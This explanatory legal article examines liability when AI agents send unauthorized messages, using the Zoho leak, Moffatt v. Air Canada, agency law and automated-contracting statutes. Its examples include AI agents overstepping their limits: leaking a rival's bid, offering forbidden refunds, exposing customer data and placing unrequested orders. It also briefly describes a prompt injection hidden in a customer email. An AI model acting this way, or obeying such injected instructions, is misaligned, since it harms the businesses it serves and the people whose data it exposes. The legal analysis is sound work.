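# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent sends messages in a business's name

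## Unauthorized messages and the legal questions they raise

Many businesses now let AI agents write and send emails, chat replies and social media posts under the company's name. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Sometimes an agent sends a message the business never authorized, such as one that offers a discount nobody approved or includes a private file. The resulting loss may fall on the business that used the agent (the deploying business), the company that made the model or the agent software (the developer), the company that supplied it (the vendor, which may also be the developer), or the customer, supplier or stranger who received the message and relied on it (the recipient).

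Courts have only begun to decide who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit calls the question unsettled in the United States. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no court in England has yet ruled on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. Lawyers therefore argue mostly from older rules that judges developed for employees, machines and careless conduct.

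In a small but much-discussed incident in India, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wrote on X on 28 November 2025 about two emails from a start-up. In the first, the start-up's founder asked whether Zoho would buy it, and disclosed another company's interest and its offer. The second came from the start-up's "browser AI agent" and contained an apology for disclosing confidential information, with the words "it was my fault as the AI agent". The Week's *“It was my fault” AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu* (2025), a news agency report, adds that disclosing a rival bid in such detail often breaches a confidentiality agreement.

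According to NDTV's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Reveals Strange Acquisition Pitch Followed By AI Apology*, Vembu did not name the start-up or the software, or say whether he had replied. His post attributes the first email to the founder, but the second email blames the agent. So the agent may have sent the pitch, drafted it for the founder to send, or had nothing to do with it. Some readers on X suspected a bluff, in which a person leaked the rival price on purpose and blamed the software.

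Even so, the rival bidder probably had more reason to complain than Zoho, since the bidder lost its secret and Zoho learned something useful. The apology did little to settle who was responsible. An AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as Frankfurt Kurnit observe, so blaming the agent does not help anyone recover a loss. It is also unclear whether anyone at the start-up had approved either the disclosure or the apology.

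### The heating firm

An invented example raises more of the legal questions at once. A UK heating firm uses a vendor's AI agent to answer customers' emails about deliveries. The firm has instructed the agent not to offer refunds. One night the agent emails 400 customers and offers each 40% back on the firm's £900 annual service plan if they renew it. That is £360 per customer, or £144,000 if all 400 accept. The agent also attaches a spreadsheet of customers' names and addresses to every email. By the time staff arrive in the morning, the firm has received the first acceptances.

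Customers who accepted the offer will want their £360, and their claim is in contract. They renewed in return for the promise, so it is the kind that English law can enforce. The open question is attribution, which means treating the email as the firm's own in law, even though nobody at the firm wrote it and the firm had forbidden it. A customer who realized that the email was a mistake would have a much weaker case, but few would have realized, because an offer of 40% back is generous yet believable.

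The email also falsely stated that the firm was running such an offer. Liability for a false statement is separate from liability in contract, and the loss is measured differently. A customer might have turned down a competitor's £700 plan because of the email and renewed at £900. If the firm refuses to pay the £360, her claim in contract would be for that amount, the value of the promise. A claim for misrepresentation would be for £200, to put her in the position she would have been in without the false statement.

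In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered false statements by chatbots. It concluded that a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's website as speaking for the business, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. The Taskforce also suggested that a court judging negligence should look for carelessness in the decisions that allowed the false statement, such as those on design, testing and deployment. The heating firm's message was an email, not a website chatbot's reply, but it came from the address customers use to reach the firm, so the same reasoning seems to apply.

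A regulator might act too. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions as they would be for an employee's, even when somebody else designed or supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but it shows how the CMA interprets consumer law, which businesses must obey.

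The spreadsheet gave each recipient the names and addresses of the firm's other customers, so the firm must also work out whether it has suffered a personal data breach, roughly a security failure that exposes personal data without authorization. It would face this question even if every customer ignored the refund offer.

The 400 emails were also advertisements, and they went out through a mail provider whose terms the firm had accepted. The provider may object to the bulk sending and suspend the account. A regulator may ask whether the firm had the customers' permission to send them marketing emails. Neither issue depends on whether the offer was true or whether the firm has to honor it.

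Last, the firm will want to recover its losses, most obviously from the vendor under their contract. According to Enyo Law, the Taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing losses between companies in an AI supply chain. The firm may have obtained an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified losses, but a careful vendor will have disclaimed or capped its liability. Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, so customers can still claim against the firm even if the contract makes the vendor bear the loss.

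The answers can easily differ, so nobody can say who is responsible for the message without specifying to whom and for what. The firm might persuade a court that the offer did not bind it and still be held responsible for the spreadsheet, or it might have to pay every customer and recover the whole sum from the vendor.

### Three kinds of unauthorized message

The same 400 emails could have had different causes. In the simplest case, the agent exceeded its instructions without anyone interfering. For example, it may have found last year's promotion in the firm's files and treated it as current.

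In another case, an outsider gets the firm's own agent to send the messages. The outsider sends what looks like a delivery query but includes an instruction to email the offer to the whole customer list, and the agent follows it. The emails still come from the firm's real address, and the agent sends them using access the firm gave it.

An impostor with no link to the firm can also use its name without using any of its systems. For example, the impostor might register a web address one letter different from the firm's and send the offer from there, possibly with their own AI agent.

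A customer cannot tell whether an agent has gone wrong by itself or under an outsider's influence, since the email arrives from the genuine address either way. A rule that protects the customer's reasonable belief will tend to treat the two cases alike, but one based on the business's fault may not. The Taskforce did distinguish them, according to Enyo Law. In its view, a company that develops or deploys an AI system would be liable for harm from the system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, but is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. That last exception matters a good deal for email agents, because a business that gives an agent its customer list and lets strangers write to it can often reduce the danger.

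A message that a person at the business wrote deliberately and later blamed on the software belongs in none of these groups. If the sceptics were right about the start-up, its email to Vembu was an ordinary human disclosure. The main evidence for telling the cases apart is the record of what the agent received and did, and a business that keeps no such records may be unable to prove which kind of message was sent.

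### Agency law, with a human clerk

Courts developed agency law long before software existed, to decide when one person's promises bind another. Much of the debate about AI agents uses its vocabulary, usually as it appears in the Restatement (Third) of Agency.

A Restatement is a book of rules with commentary from the American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, lawyers and law professors. The American Law Institute (2025) describes Restatements as addressed mainly to courts. They set out the common law, the law that judges make by deciding cases, as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. A Restatement is not a statute and has no binding force of its own, but US law students learn to regard it as "highly persuasive", a phrase quoted in *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022), and courts in every US jurisdiction cite Restatements routinely. In a single fiscal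 year, courts in 49 states and the District of Columbia cited Restatements and the Institute's similar "Principles" more than 1,000 times, by the Institute's count.

A Restatement section becomes a state's law when that state's courts adopt it, which they do piece by piece. In 2026, for example, New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted one section of the Restatement on lawyers as its test for when a lawyer owes a duty to a non-client, according to the American Law Institute's *New Jersey and Idaho Supreme Courts Adopt Restatement Sections* (2026). The Restatement does not bind English courts, but they use most of the same terms in broadly the same way, so the definitions work for the heating firm too.

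Suppose the firm also has a showroom and hires a clerk to sell service plans there at list price. The manager tells the clerk never to give discounts.

The clerk is the firm's legal agent, and the firm is the principal. Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit.

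An AI agent does not fit this definition. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on the subject that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". Riedl and Desai (2025) give the reasons in *AI Agents and the Law*: software does not agree to anyone's control, and the penalties that keep human agents in line do not work on it. Here, "legal agent" means a person in the clerk's position, and "AI agent" means the software.

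Actual authority is the power that the principal in fact gave the agent. Under section 2.01, the clerk has it if, when acting, the clerk reasonably believes from what the firm has said or done that the firm wants the act done. The manager gave the clerk express authority by telling the clerk to sell plans. The rest of the clerk's actual authority is implied. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Nobody told the clerk to take card payments or print receipts, but selling plans involves both. In the casebook's example, a driver who takes a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system.

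The discount is outside the clerk's actual authority because the manager forbade it. A legal agent who exceeds their authority may owe the principal money. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent told to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery who spends $150. If the extra $50 was beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes it to the principal, but the heating firm has no such claim against its software.

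Apparent authority protects the customer who could not have known about the manager's instruction. Under section 2.03, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct. The firm put the clerk behind the counter with a name badge and a till. If the clerk offers a customer 10% off, the customer can reasonably suppose that showroom clerks may do that, and the firm has to honor the discount. A customer offered 90% off ought to doubt that the clerk has the authority to give it. A man in the car park who merely claims to work for the firm has no apparent authority, because the firm did nothing to create that belief. Dismissing the clerk does not by itself end apparent authority. Under section 3.11, it lasts until the customer can no longer reasonably believe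 in it, so a regular customer who has not heard about the dismissal may still be able to rely on the clerk's word.

Section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", and one dispute is whether software could count as such an actor.

Estoppel, in section 2.05, deals with cases where the principal did nothing to confer authority on anyone. Imagine that the counter is empty and a stranger steps behind it, sells a plan and pockets a £200 deposit. The firm never held the stranger out as its clerk. It may still be liable to the customer if it carelessly caused the customer's belief, or if it knew of the belief and did not take reasonable steps to correct it, for instance because the manager watched the sale and kept quiet. The customer must also have been justified in relying on the sale and have changed position to his or her cost, here by handing over the deposit. Of all these rules, estoppel has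 the most obvious bearing on the impostor with the look-alike web address. A firm that learns of the fake emails and warns nobody is in a worse position than one that never knew. (English judges tend to explain apparent authority itself as a kind of estoppel, so the American boundary between the two does not carry over exactly.)

Section 4.01 defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which then counts as if the principal had authorized it from the start. If the manager finds the clerk's discounted contract the next morning, understands what happened, and decides to let it stand, the discount from then on binds the firm as fully as a list-price sale. In *Ratification*, DeMott stresses that the principal alone decides. The principal must also know what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a jury instruction for US federal courts on the West Coast,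 requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal who has full knowledge of the relevant events.

A 2018 decision of the same court applied these rules to unwanted advertising by text message. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018), the company AC Referral had sent the message, and the plaintiff argued that three lenders and two marketing companies had ratified it. The argument failed against four of the five because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. It also failed against the fifth, which did have an agency relationship with AC Referral, because that company did not know the message was unlawful and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The second condition suggests that a business that has such information cannot protect itself simply by failing to investigate.

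The heating firm's staff learn what the agent sent when they read their inbox in the morning. If they then process the renewals and keep the £900 payments without mentioning the offer, the customers will argue that the firm has accepted the benefit of the email and must therefore honour the offer. A prompt retraction would weaken that argument, but it would not undo a contract already formed through apparent authority.

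### Four views

A program cannot be a legal agent, so none of these rules applies directly to the heating firm's software, and lawyers disagree about how to assign responsibility. One view is that the AI agent is a tool like any other, so every message it sends is the business's own. Another is that courts should apply the ordinary rules of agency by analogy and ask what authority the business gave the software, or led the recipient to believe it had. A third is that liability should depend on how carefully the business chose, tested and supervised the agent. A fourth is that developers and vendors should share responsibility, because they shape what the agent can do and are often better placed than the business to prevent mistakes.

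## The view that the agent is a tool and every message is the business's own

On the tool view, a message sent by an AI agent is the business's own, just like an invoice emailed by its accounting software. If the invoice has the wrong total, it is still the business's invoice, because the business chose to send its invoices that way. Whether the software or the AI agent had authority to send the message is irrelevant on this view, because authority concerns what one person may do on behalf of another, and the business is the only person on the sending side.

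Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, takes this view in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), a review of the article, quotes DeMott's description of an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". The software is not the legal agent of either one, even when it works for long stretches without supervision, because a legal agent has to be a person.

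DeMott also considers what would follow if courts did call software an agent. A legal agent can owe money to the principal and to outsiders, so it needs assets of its own, and software has none. The law would also treat the business as knowing the material facts its software holds, which could be many. DeMott warns against borrowing only parts of agency law, because its terms lose their meaning without the surrounding rules.

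The Restatement supports this position. Under section 1.04, only a person can be a principal or an agent. Comment e, which Powell examines in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Animals fall into the same category, and the Restatement's notes cite a Massachusetts case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute. A dog is a better comparison for an AI agent than accounting software is, because it has purposes of its own and does things its owner did not foresee. It is still an instrument despite being unpredictable, and nobody would ask whether it had authority.

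Powell draws the opposite conclusion from the same comment, arguing that systems able to cope with unanticipated events should count as legal persons. The drafters qualified their description of computer programs with "at present", and Powell thinks they had in mind simpler software that only followed its programming. DeMott, however, was writing about current AI agents and still called them instrumentalities, even though the technology has changed since 2006. Mik also points out that legal personality comes from a legislature's decision, not from technical sophistication. After reviewing British, Australian and American law, Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland agrees that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), McCullagh regards "AI agent" as a technological label, not an accurate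 legal description.

DeMott leaves some room for agency law. If a business holds its software out to customers, she thinks the rules on apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability". Mik disagrees and takes the tool view in its purest form. If the software is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does, and apparent authority adds nothing. Mik also doubts that customers see two parties. Someone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks they are dealing with Amazon, not with a representative whose authority might be limited. The heating firm's customers were in much the same position, because the email came from the firm's usual address and was about its own service plan. Few would have wondered about the authority of whatever wrote it.

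### Statutes on automated contracting

Legislators dealt with part of this question before modern AI existed. The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a template that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for state legislatures to enact. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

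UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar automatic system that can start an action or answer an electronic message "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that answers customers' emails easily fits this definition. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and so can an electronic agent and a human customer. Massachusetts law uses almost identical wording (General Court of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, *Section 14*).

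The drafters' comments explicitly call an electronic agent a "tool" of the person who employs it, and add that someone who employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when it receives information within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. Neither company can escape the contract by arguing that no human intended it, because the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

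Section 14 is narrower than these comments might suggest. It removes the objection that no human took part in forming the contract, and leaves the rest to ordinary contract law, including the rules on mistake. The drafters also left attribution to law outside the Act, so a customer who relies on UETA must use other law to show that the message was the business's own. The drafters assert in their introductory note that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not anyone reviewed them, but such notes explain a statute and legislatures do not usually enact them.

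The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but thought AI might one day produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to take account of the new abilities. A business might cite this passage to argue that its AI agent is no longer a mere tool, but the argument looks weak because the definition depends on whether a person reviewed the action, not on how the software arrived at it.

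The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to interstate and foreign commerce, including in New York. Under section 101(h), a contract does not lose its effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This condition assumes the attribution that the tool view needs to prove. The American statutes confirm that a business can make contracts through software, but a court still needs another rule to decide whether a particular message was the business's.

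Article 12 of the United Nations' Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 has the same gap. It protects a contract from the objection that no natural person "reviewed or intervened in" each of the automated system's actions, but it does not specify whose actions they were. The Convention has been in force since 2013, but only in countries that have joined it, such as Singapore. It also excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not help the heating firm's customers even if the UK joined.

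The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) fills the gap. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that writes template laws on international trade, adopted it in July 2024. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed on their own procedure for attribution, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person cannot avoid attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The Model Law expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can lead to different outputs. It therefore leaves much less room than UETA does for arguing that an unpredictable AI agent falls outside the rule.

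UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". To identify the user, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, along with the nature of the contract and the parties' usual practices. The user need not have known about the particular action. Article 7 covers only which person an output is attributed to, and that person's liability depends on other law. The article is also not meant to displace agency law, so a person may use the system on someone else's behalf.

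The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Many countries may eventually do so, since more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Meanwhile, companies that deal with each other regularly can put an attribution rule in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose that build on the Model Law. The draft was prepared for the European Law Institute, which had not approved it as of May 2026.

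### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a business's responsibility for its chatbot. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading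 words".

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and held the airline responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He discusses attribution only in paragraph 27, where he cites no authority on agency.

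Moffatt had to prove more than attribution, because Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate (para. 28). He also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not (para. 29).

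The finding of carelessness rested on little evidence. Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, and the decision does not discuss how the airline tested or monitored it. Rivers relied mainly on the airline's failure to explain why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. That comes close to inferring carelessness from the mistake itself. A business with good testing records might have had a real defense against the finding of carelessness, though the chatbot's statement would still have been treated as its own.

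Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. In practice, Air Canada had to give Moffatt the discount its chatbot had described, even though the legal basis for the award was a false statement and not a contract.

As a small-claims ruling, the decision does not bind any other court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an Air Canada employee argued the airline's case, and the airline did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Other judges may well find paragraph 27 persuasive, but nobody in the case tested its reasoning against a serious argument that the chatbot acted outside its authority.

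### The Munich ruling and the FTC

Google made a fuller defense in Germany and also lost. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the Regional Court of Munich held the company directly liable on 9 June 2026 for false claims in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this argument and held that the summaries were "the defendant's own statements". Air Canada's similar argument about its policy page had also failed.

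The ruling was not yet final in late June 2026. It concerned harm to outsiders' reputations, so the court did not have to decide whether a promise by an AI system binds a business in contract. The court also did not have to decide whether the developer or the deploying business was responsible, because Google was both. A firm that uses a vendor's agent could argue that its position differs because of the vendor's role. That argument would be difficult to make if the vendor's software wrote the message but the firm's name was on it.

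Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has described AI agents as tools. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticized companies for talking about agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he argued, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan called his remarks the clearest message yet from a Trump administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

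Ferguson's example is easier than the heating firm's problem because his tool does what its user told it to do, whereas the firm had told its agent not to offer refunds. His remarks indicate how the FTC may approach a company that blames its software, but they are not a ruling or a regulation. They are consistent with his earlier position on Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. As a commissioner, Ferguson opposed penalizing Rytr for what its customers might do with the tool, and the FTC later dropped its order against the company. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally consider the user's responsibility first, though the FTC has since begun investigating developers as well.

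The UK's CMA reaches much the same result by comparing an AI agent to an employee rather than a tool. The choice of comparison may not matter much for consumer protection, but it can matter a great deal in contract law, because an employee's promise does not always bind the employer.

### Answering for more than an employee's mistakes

Under agency law, the heating firm need not honor a showroom clerk's offer of 90% off, because any customer ought to doubt it. Critics of the tool view can object that it removes this protection. If authority is irrelevant, the firm seems to be bound by anything its software writes, however absurd, and a business that replaced its clerks with AI agents would take on more liability without having been careless.

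Even if a court attributes the 90% offer to the firm, it must still decide whether the customer can hold the firm to it. A customer who knew, or should have known, that the offer was a mistake generally cannot. UETA leaves the law of mistake in place, and the UNCITRAL Model Law has an optional article on unexpected actions. The firm would probably escape the offer whether the clerk or the software made it, and for similar reasons.

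A defender of the tool view can also question the comparison with a disobedient clerk. If the firm's owner means to offer 4% off but types 40%, the owner cannot argue that the keyboard exceeded its authority. Agency law limits a principal's responsibility partly because an agent is another person, who may disobey and can be liable to the principal for doing so. With software, the mismatch between what the business wanted and what it sent arises in the business's own equipment. The business may be able to reduce such mismatches, for example by blocking any outgoing email that mentions a price, while the customer cannot see or change the agent's instructions.

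That reply does not remove the difference entirely. Suppose the firm uses the agent only for questions about deliveries, but the agent emails a manufacturer and orders £60,000 worth of boilers. If a human delivery clerk had sent the order, the manufacturer would have to show that the firm had led it to believe such clerks could buy boilers, and it might well fail. On the tool view, the order is the firm's unless the manufacturer knew or should have known that something was wrong, and an order of ordinary size from a genuine address might not look wrong. So the critics are right that a business can be responsible for more when an agent sends its messages than when an employee does.

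Defenders of the tool view can accept that result and argue that it is fair. The business saved money by removing the person who would have checked the order, so it is reasonable for the business to bear the cost of an error that person would have caught. This argument is good for routine sales messages, where the business profits from automation every day, but weaker when the manufacturer could easily have telephoned to confirm an unusual order.

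Under the tool view, a business can be liable for fewer false statements than if an employee had made them. An employer is generally liable for a careless statement an employee makes on the job, even if the employer chose and trained the employee well. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so a customer who sues for negligence must show that the business itself was careless, as Moffatt did. If the business tested the agent thoroughly and the agent still gave false information, the claim may fail.

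*Acting with AI* (2026) notes that when an AI agent plans and carries out a task over many steps, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. The paper therefore distinguishes "pure tool use", which ordinary product liability rules cover, from cases in which the software departs from what anyone wanted. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper likewise reject the idea that AI systems are "mere tools", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). But they also reject legal personality for AI and insist that liability must ultimately fall on people or organizations. They disagree with DeMott mostly about how a court should identify the responsible person, and much less about whether it must find one.

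### The heating firm's 400 emails

Under the tool view, the agent's messages are the heating firm's own. The firm put the agent to work, gave it instructions and the customer list, and stood to gain from the renewals. Under UNCITRAL's factors, the firm is clearly the user, even if the vendor runs the software on its own servers. The instruction not to offer refunds makes no difference, because it concerned how the firm's own tool should work and no customer could have seen it.

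None of the statutes above governs the firm's dealings with its customers, and English law has no equivalent of UETA's section 14. But English judges have long accepted that a business can make a contract through a machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 case about a car park's automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready for use. The comparison is imperfect because a ticket machine makes the offer its owner planned, while the heating firm's agent made one the firm had forbidden. On the tool view, the emails were still the firm's offers, and this difference matters only to whether the firm can rely on mistake. A customer who accepted in good faith can claim the £360 unless the firm shows that she knew or should have known about the error. With a discount of 40%, the firm would probably be unable to show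 this for most of the 400.

If the contract claim failed, the customer who turned down the £700 plan could still claim her £200 for misrepresentation. English law would make this easier for her than it was for Moffatt. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement led a customer into a contract with it must pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement was true. Nobody at the heating firm believed there was a 40% offer, so good testing records might not be enough for it to avoid liability.

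Under the tool view, the firm is also the sender of the spreadsheet, though data protection law has its own tests for the legal consequences. UNCITRAL's rule does not affect any claim the firm has against the vendor over the system's design or operation.

The result is less certain if an outsider tricked the agent into sending the emails. The agent was still the firm's tool, but the firm could argue that the outsider was the person using it "for that purpose". On the tool view, a message that an impostor sends from a look-alike address is clearly not the firm's, because the impostor used their own software.

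## The view that ordinary agency rules should decide

On the agency view, a message from an AI agent binds the business if and only if the same message from a human agent would. The heating firm must therefore honor an offer its software sent if it would have to honor the same offer from a clerk in the same job. Courts would borrow only the rules on authority, which they have long used to decide how far a stranger can rely on a business's representative. They would not have to pretend that the software agreed to work for the firm.

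In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) cites versions of this argument from the 1990s. John Fischer argued in 1997 that when a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer later pointed out that agency law already allows for agents who use their own judgment and sometimes do the opposite of what the principal wanted. On that account, software that ignores an instruction raises a problem judges have long dealt with in cases about disobedient agents.

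Kolt describes Samir Chopra and Laurence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) as the most comprehensive treatment. Chopra and White suggest that AI agents could be "constructive agents", which means that courts would treat them as agents without a real agency agreement. They also distinguish three kinds of error: mistakes in the rules a business sets, mistakes in what the software infers from those rules, and malfunctions. If the heating firm's software found last year's promotion and took it for a current one, it made the second kind. A customer cannot tell which kind of error occurred, and agency rules do not require her to.

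A customer often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote an email, and a business may have both answering the same inbox. If software's promises bound a business more or less tightly than a clerk's, the customer's rights would depend on a fact that only the business knows.

Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if principals could disown their agents too easily, they would keep the profitable contracts and reject the bad ones. Third parties could then never rely on an agent, and principals would lose the benefit of having one.

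Agency rules also protect the business, because they would let the heating firm dispute the £60,000 boiler order just as if a delivery clerk had placed it. A business would take on no extra liability by replacing its clerks with software.

### Doubts about the analogy

Some scholars find agency law useful but do not conclude that its ordinary rules should decide who is responsible. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens" on the design and regulation of AI agents and does not examine how courts would apply it to them. Desai and Riedl use it to identify harms to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority and people not knowing whom they are dealing with. They reject applying it directly and prefer to rely on engineering. An AI agent acts largely through APIs, the fixed interfaces through which one program makes requests of another, and a shop can program its checkout to refuse any price the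 shop has not approved. Such controls are effective against unauthorized refunds and orders but less effective against unauthorized promises, because an agent that writes free text can offer a discount that the checkout later refuses. Someone must then decide whether the offer binds the shop.

Scholars also disagree about which AI agents the analogy suits. Kolt, citing Chopra and White, suggests a spectrum on which the case for agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful as autonomy increases, because a principal is not responsible for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority. For messages, Chesterman's worry seems overstated. Apparent authority depends on what the recipient saw, so an ordinary-looking offer can bind the business even if the software produced it in a strange way. Bizarre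 messages will usually fall outside the rule, but few people rely on them.

A harder problem arises when the business wins, because the recipient can't sue the software instead. A human agent who makes an unauthorized deal is usually liable to the other party for claiming authority he or she lacked. If the boiler manufacturer lost to the firm, it could at least sue a human clerk, although few clerks could pay for £60,000 worth of boilers. Treating the software exactly like a clerk therefore leaves the recipient a little worse off than if a human had made the deal.

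### The elements of apparent authority

A court would start with what the business showed the recipient. An email from the firm's domain shows that the sender had access to its mail system, but a trainee has that access too. A job title or a place on the website is usually stronger evidence of authority. A business that puts a "Customer support" chat window on its order page leads visitors to think the chat can deal with orders, as a person in that job normally could. Past dealings may be better evidence still. If the heating firm had paid for two earlier boiler orders from its software without complaint, the manufacturer could reasonably treat the third as authorized.

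The recipient's belief must also come from what the business itself showed. Someone who reads on a forum that a shop's chatbot gives discounts to anyone who begs may honestly believe it, but the shop did not create that belief. A claim based on a message from a look-alike web address fails for the same reason.

An agent cannot gain authority just by claiming to have it, since otherwise any agent could enlarge its powers by lying. In *Armagas v Mundogas*, an English case from 1986, a ship-chartering manager falsely claimed to have approval for a three-year charter. The other side knew he could not normally agree to such a deal alone, and the House of Lords held that his claim did not give him the authority he lacked. Under the same rule, an AI agent that writes "I am authorized to give you 80% off" does not gain that authority by saying so.

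*First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993) is an awkward exception to this rule. The Court of Appeal held a bank to its manager's letter even though the customer knew he could not approve credit himself, because someone in his position could be expected to pass on head office's decision. By analogy, an AI agent's message that "your refund has been approved" might bind a business even when "I have decided to refund you" would not, since support staff routinely pass on other people's decisions.

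Secret instructions do not defeat apparent authority. Delaney (2026) writes in *Agency reimagined*, a note on Australian law, that internal limits are irrelevant unless the business communicates them to third parties. The business can easily announce its limits, whereas a customer has no way to discover undisclosed ones.

Finally, the belief must be reasonable. The size of the discount, normal practice in the trade and how the offer came about all count. When a business invites customers to use its chatbot for answers, it seems they can sometimes reasonably rely on those answers, even though the business might argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. What is reasonable may change as people gain experience with AI agents. Frequent errors would make customers more suspicious, but a surprising discount would be easier to believe if shops routinely let software negotiate.

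### False and defamatory messages

Apparent authority also matters for torts, which are civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for a tort that an agent commits while dealing or communicating with a third party, if actions the agent took with apparent authority make up the tort or help the agent conceal it. Misrepresentation and defamation are typical examples, because a false statement often does more damage when it seems to come from an organization.

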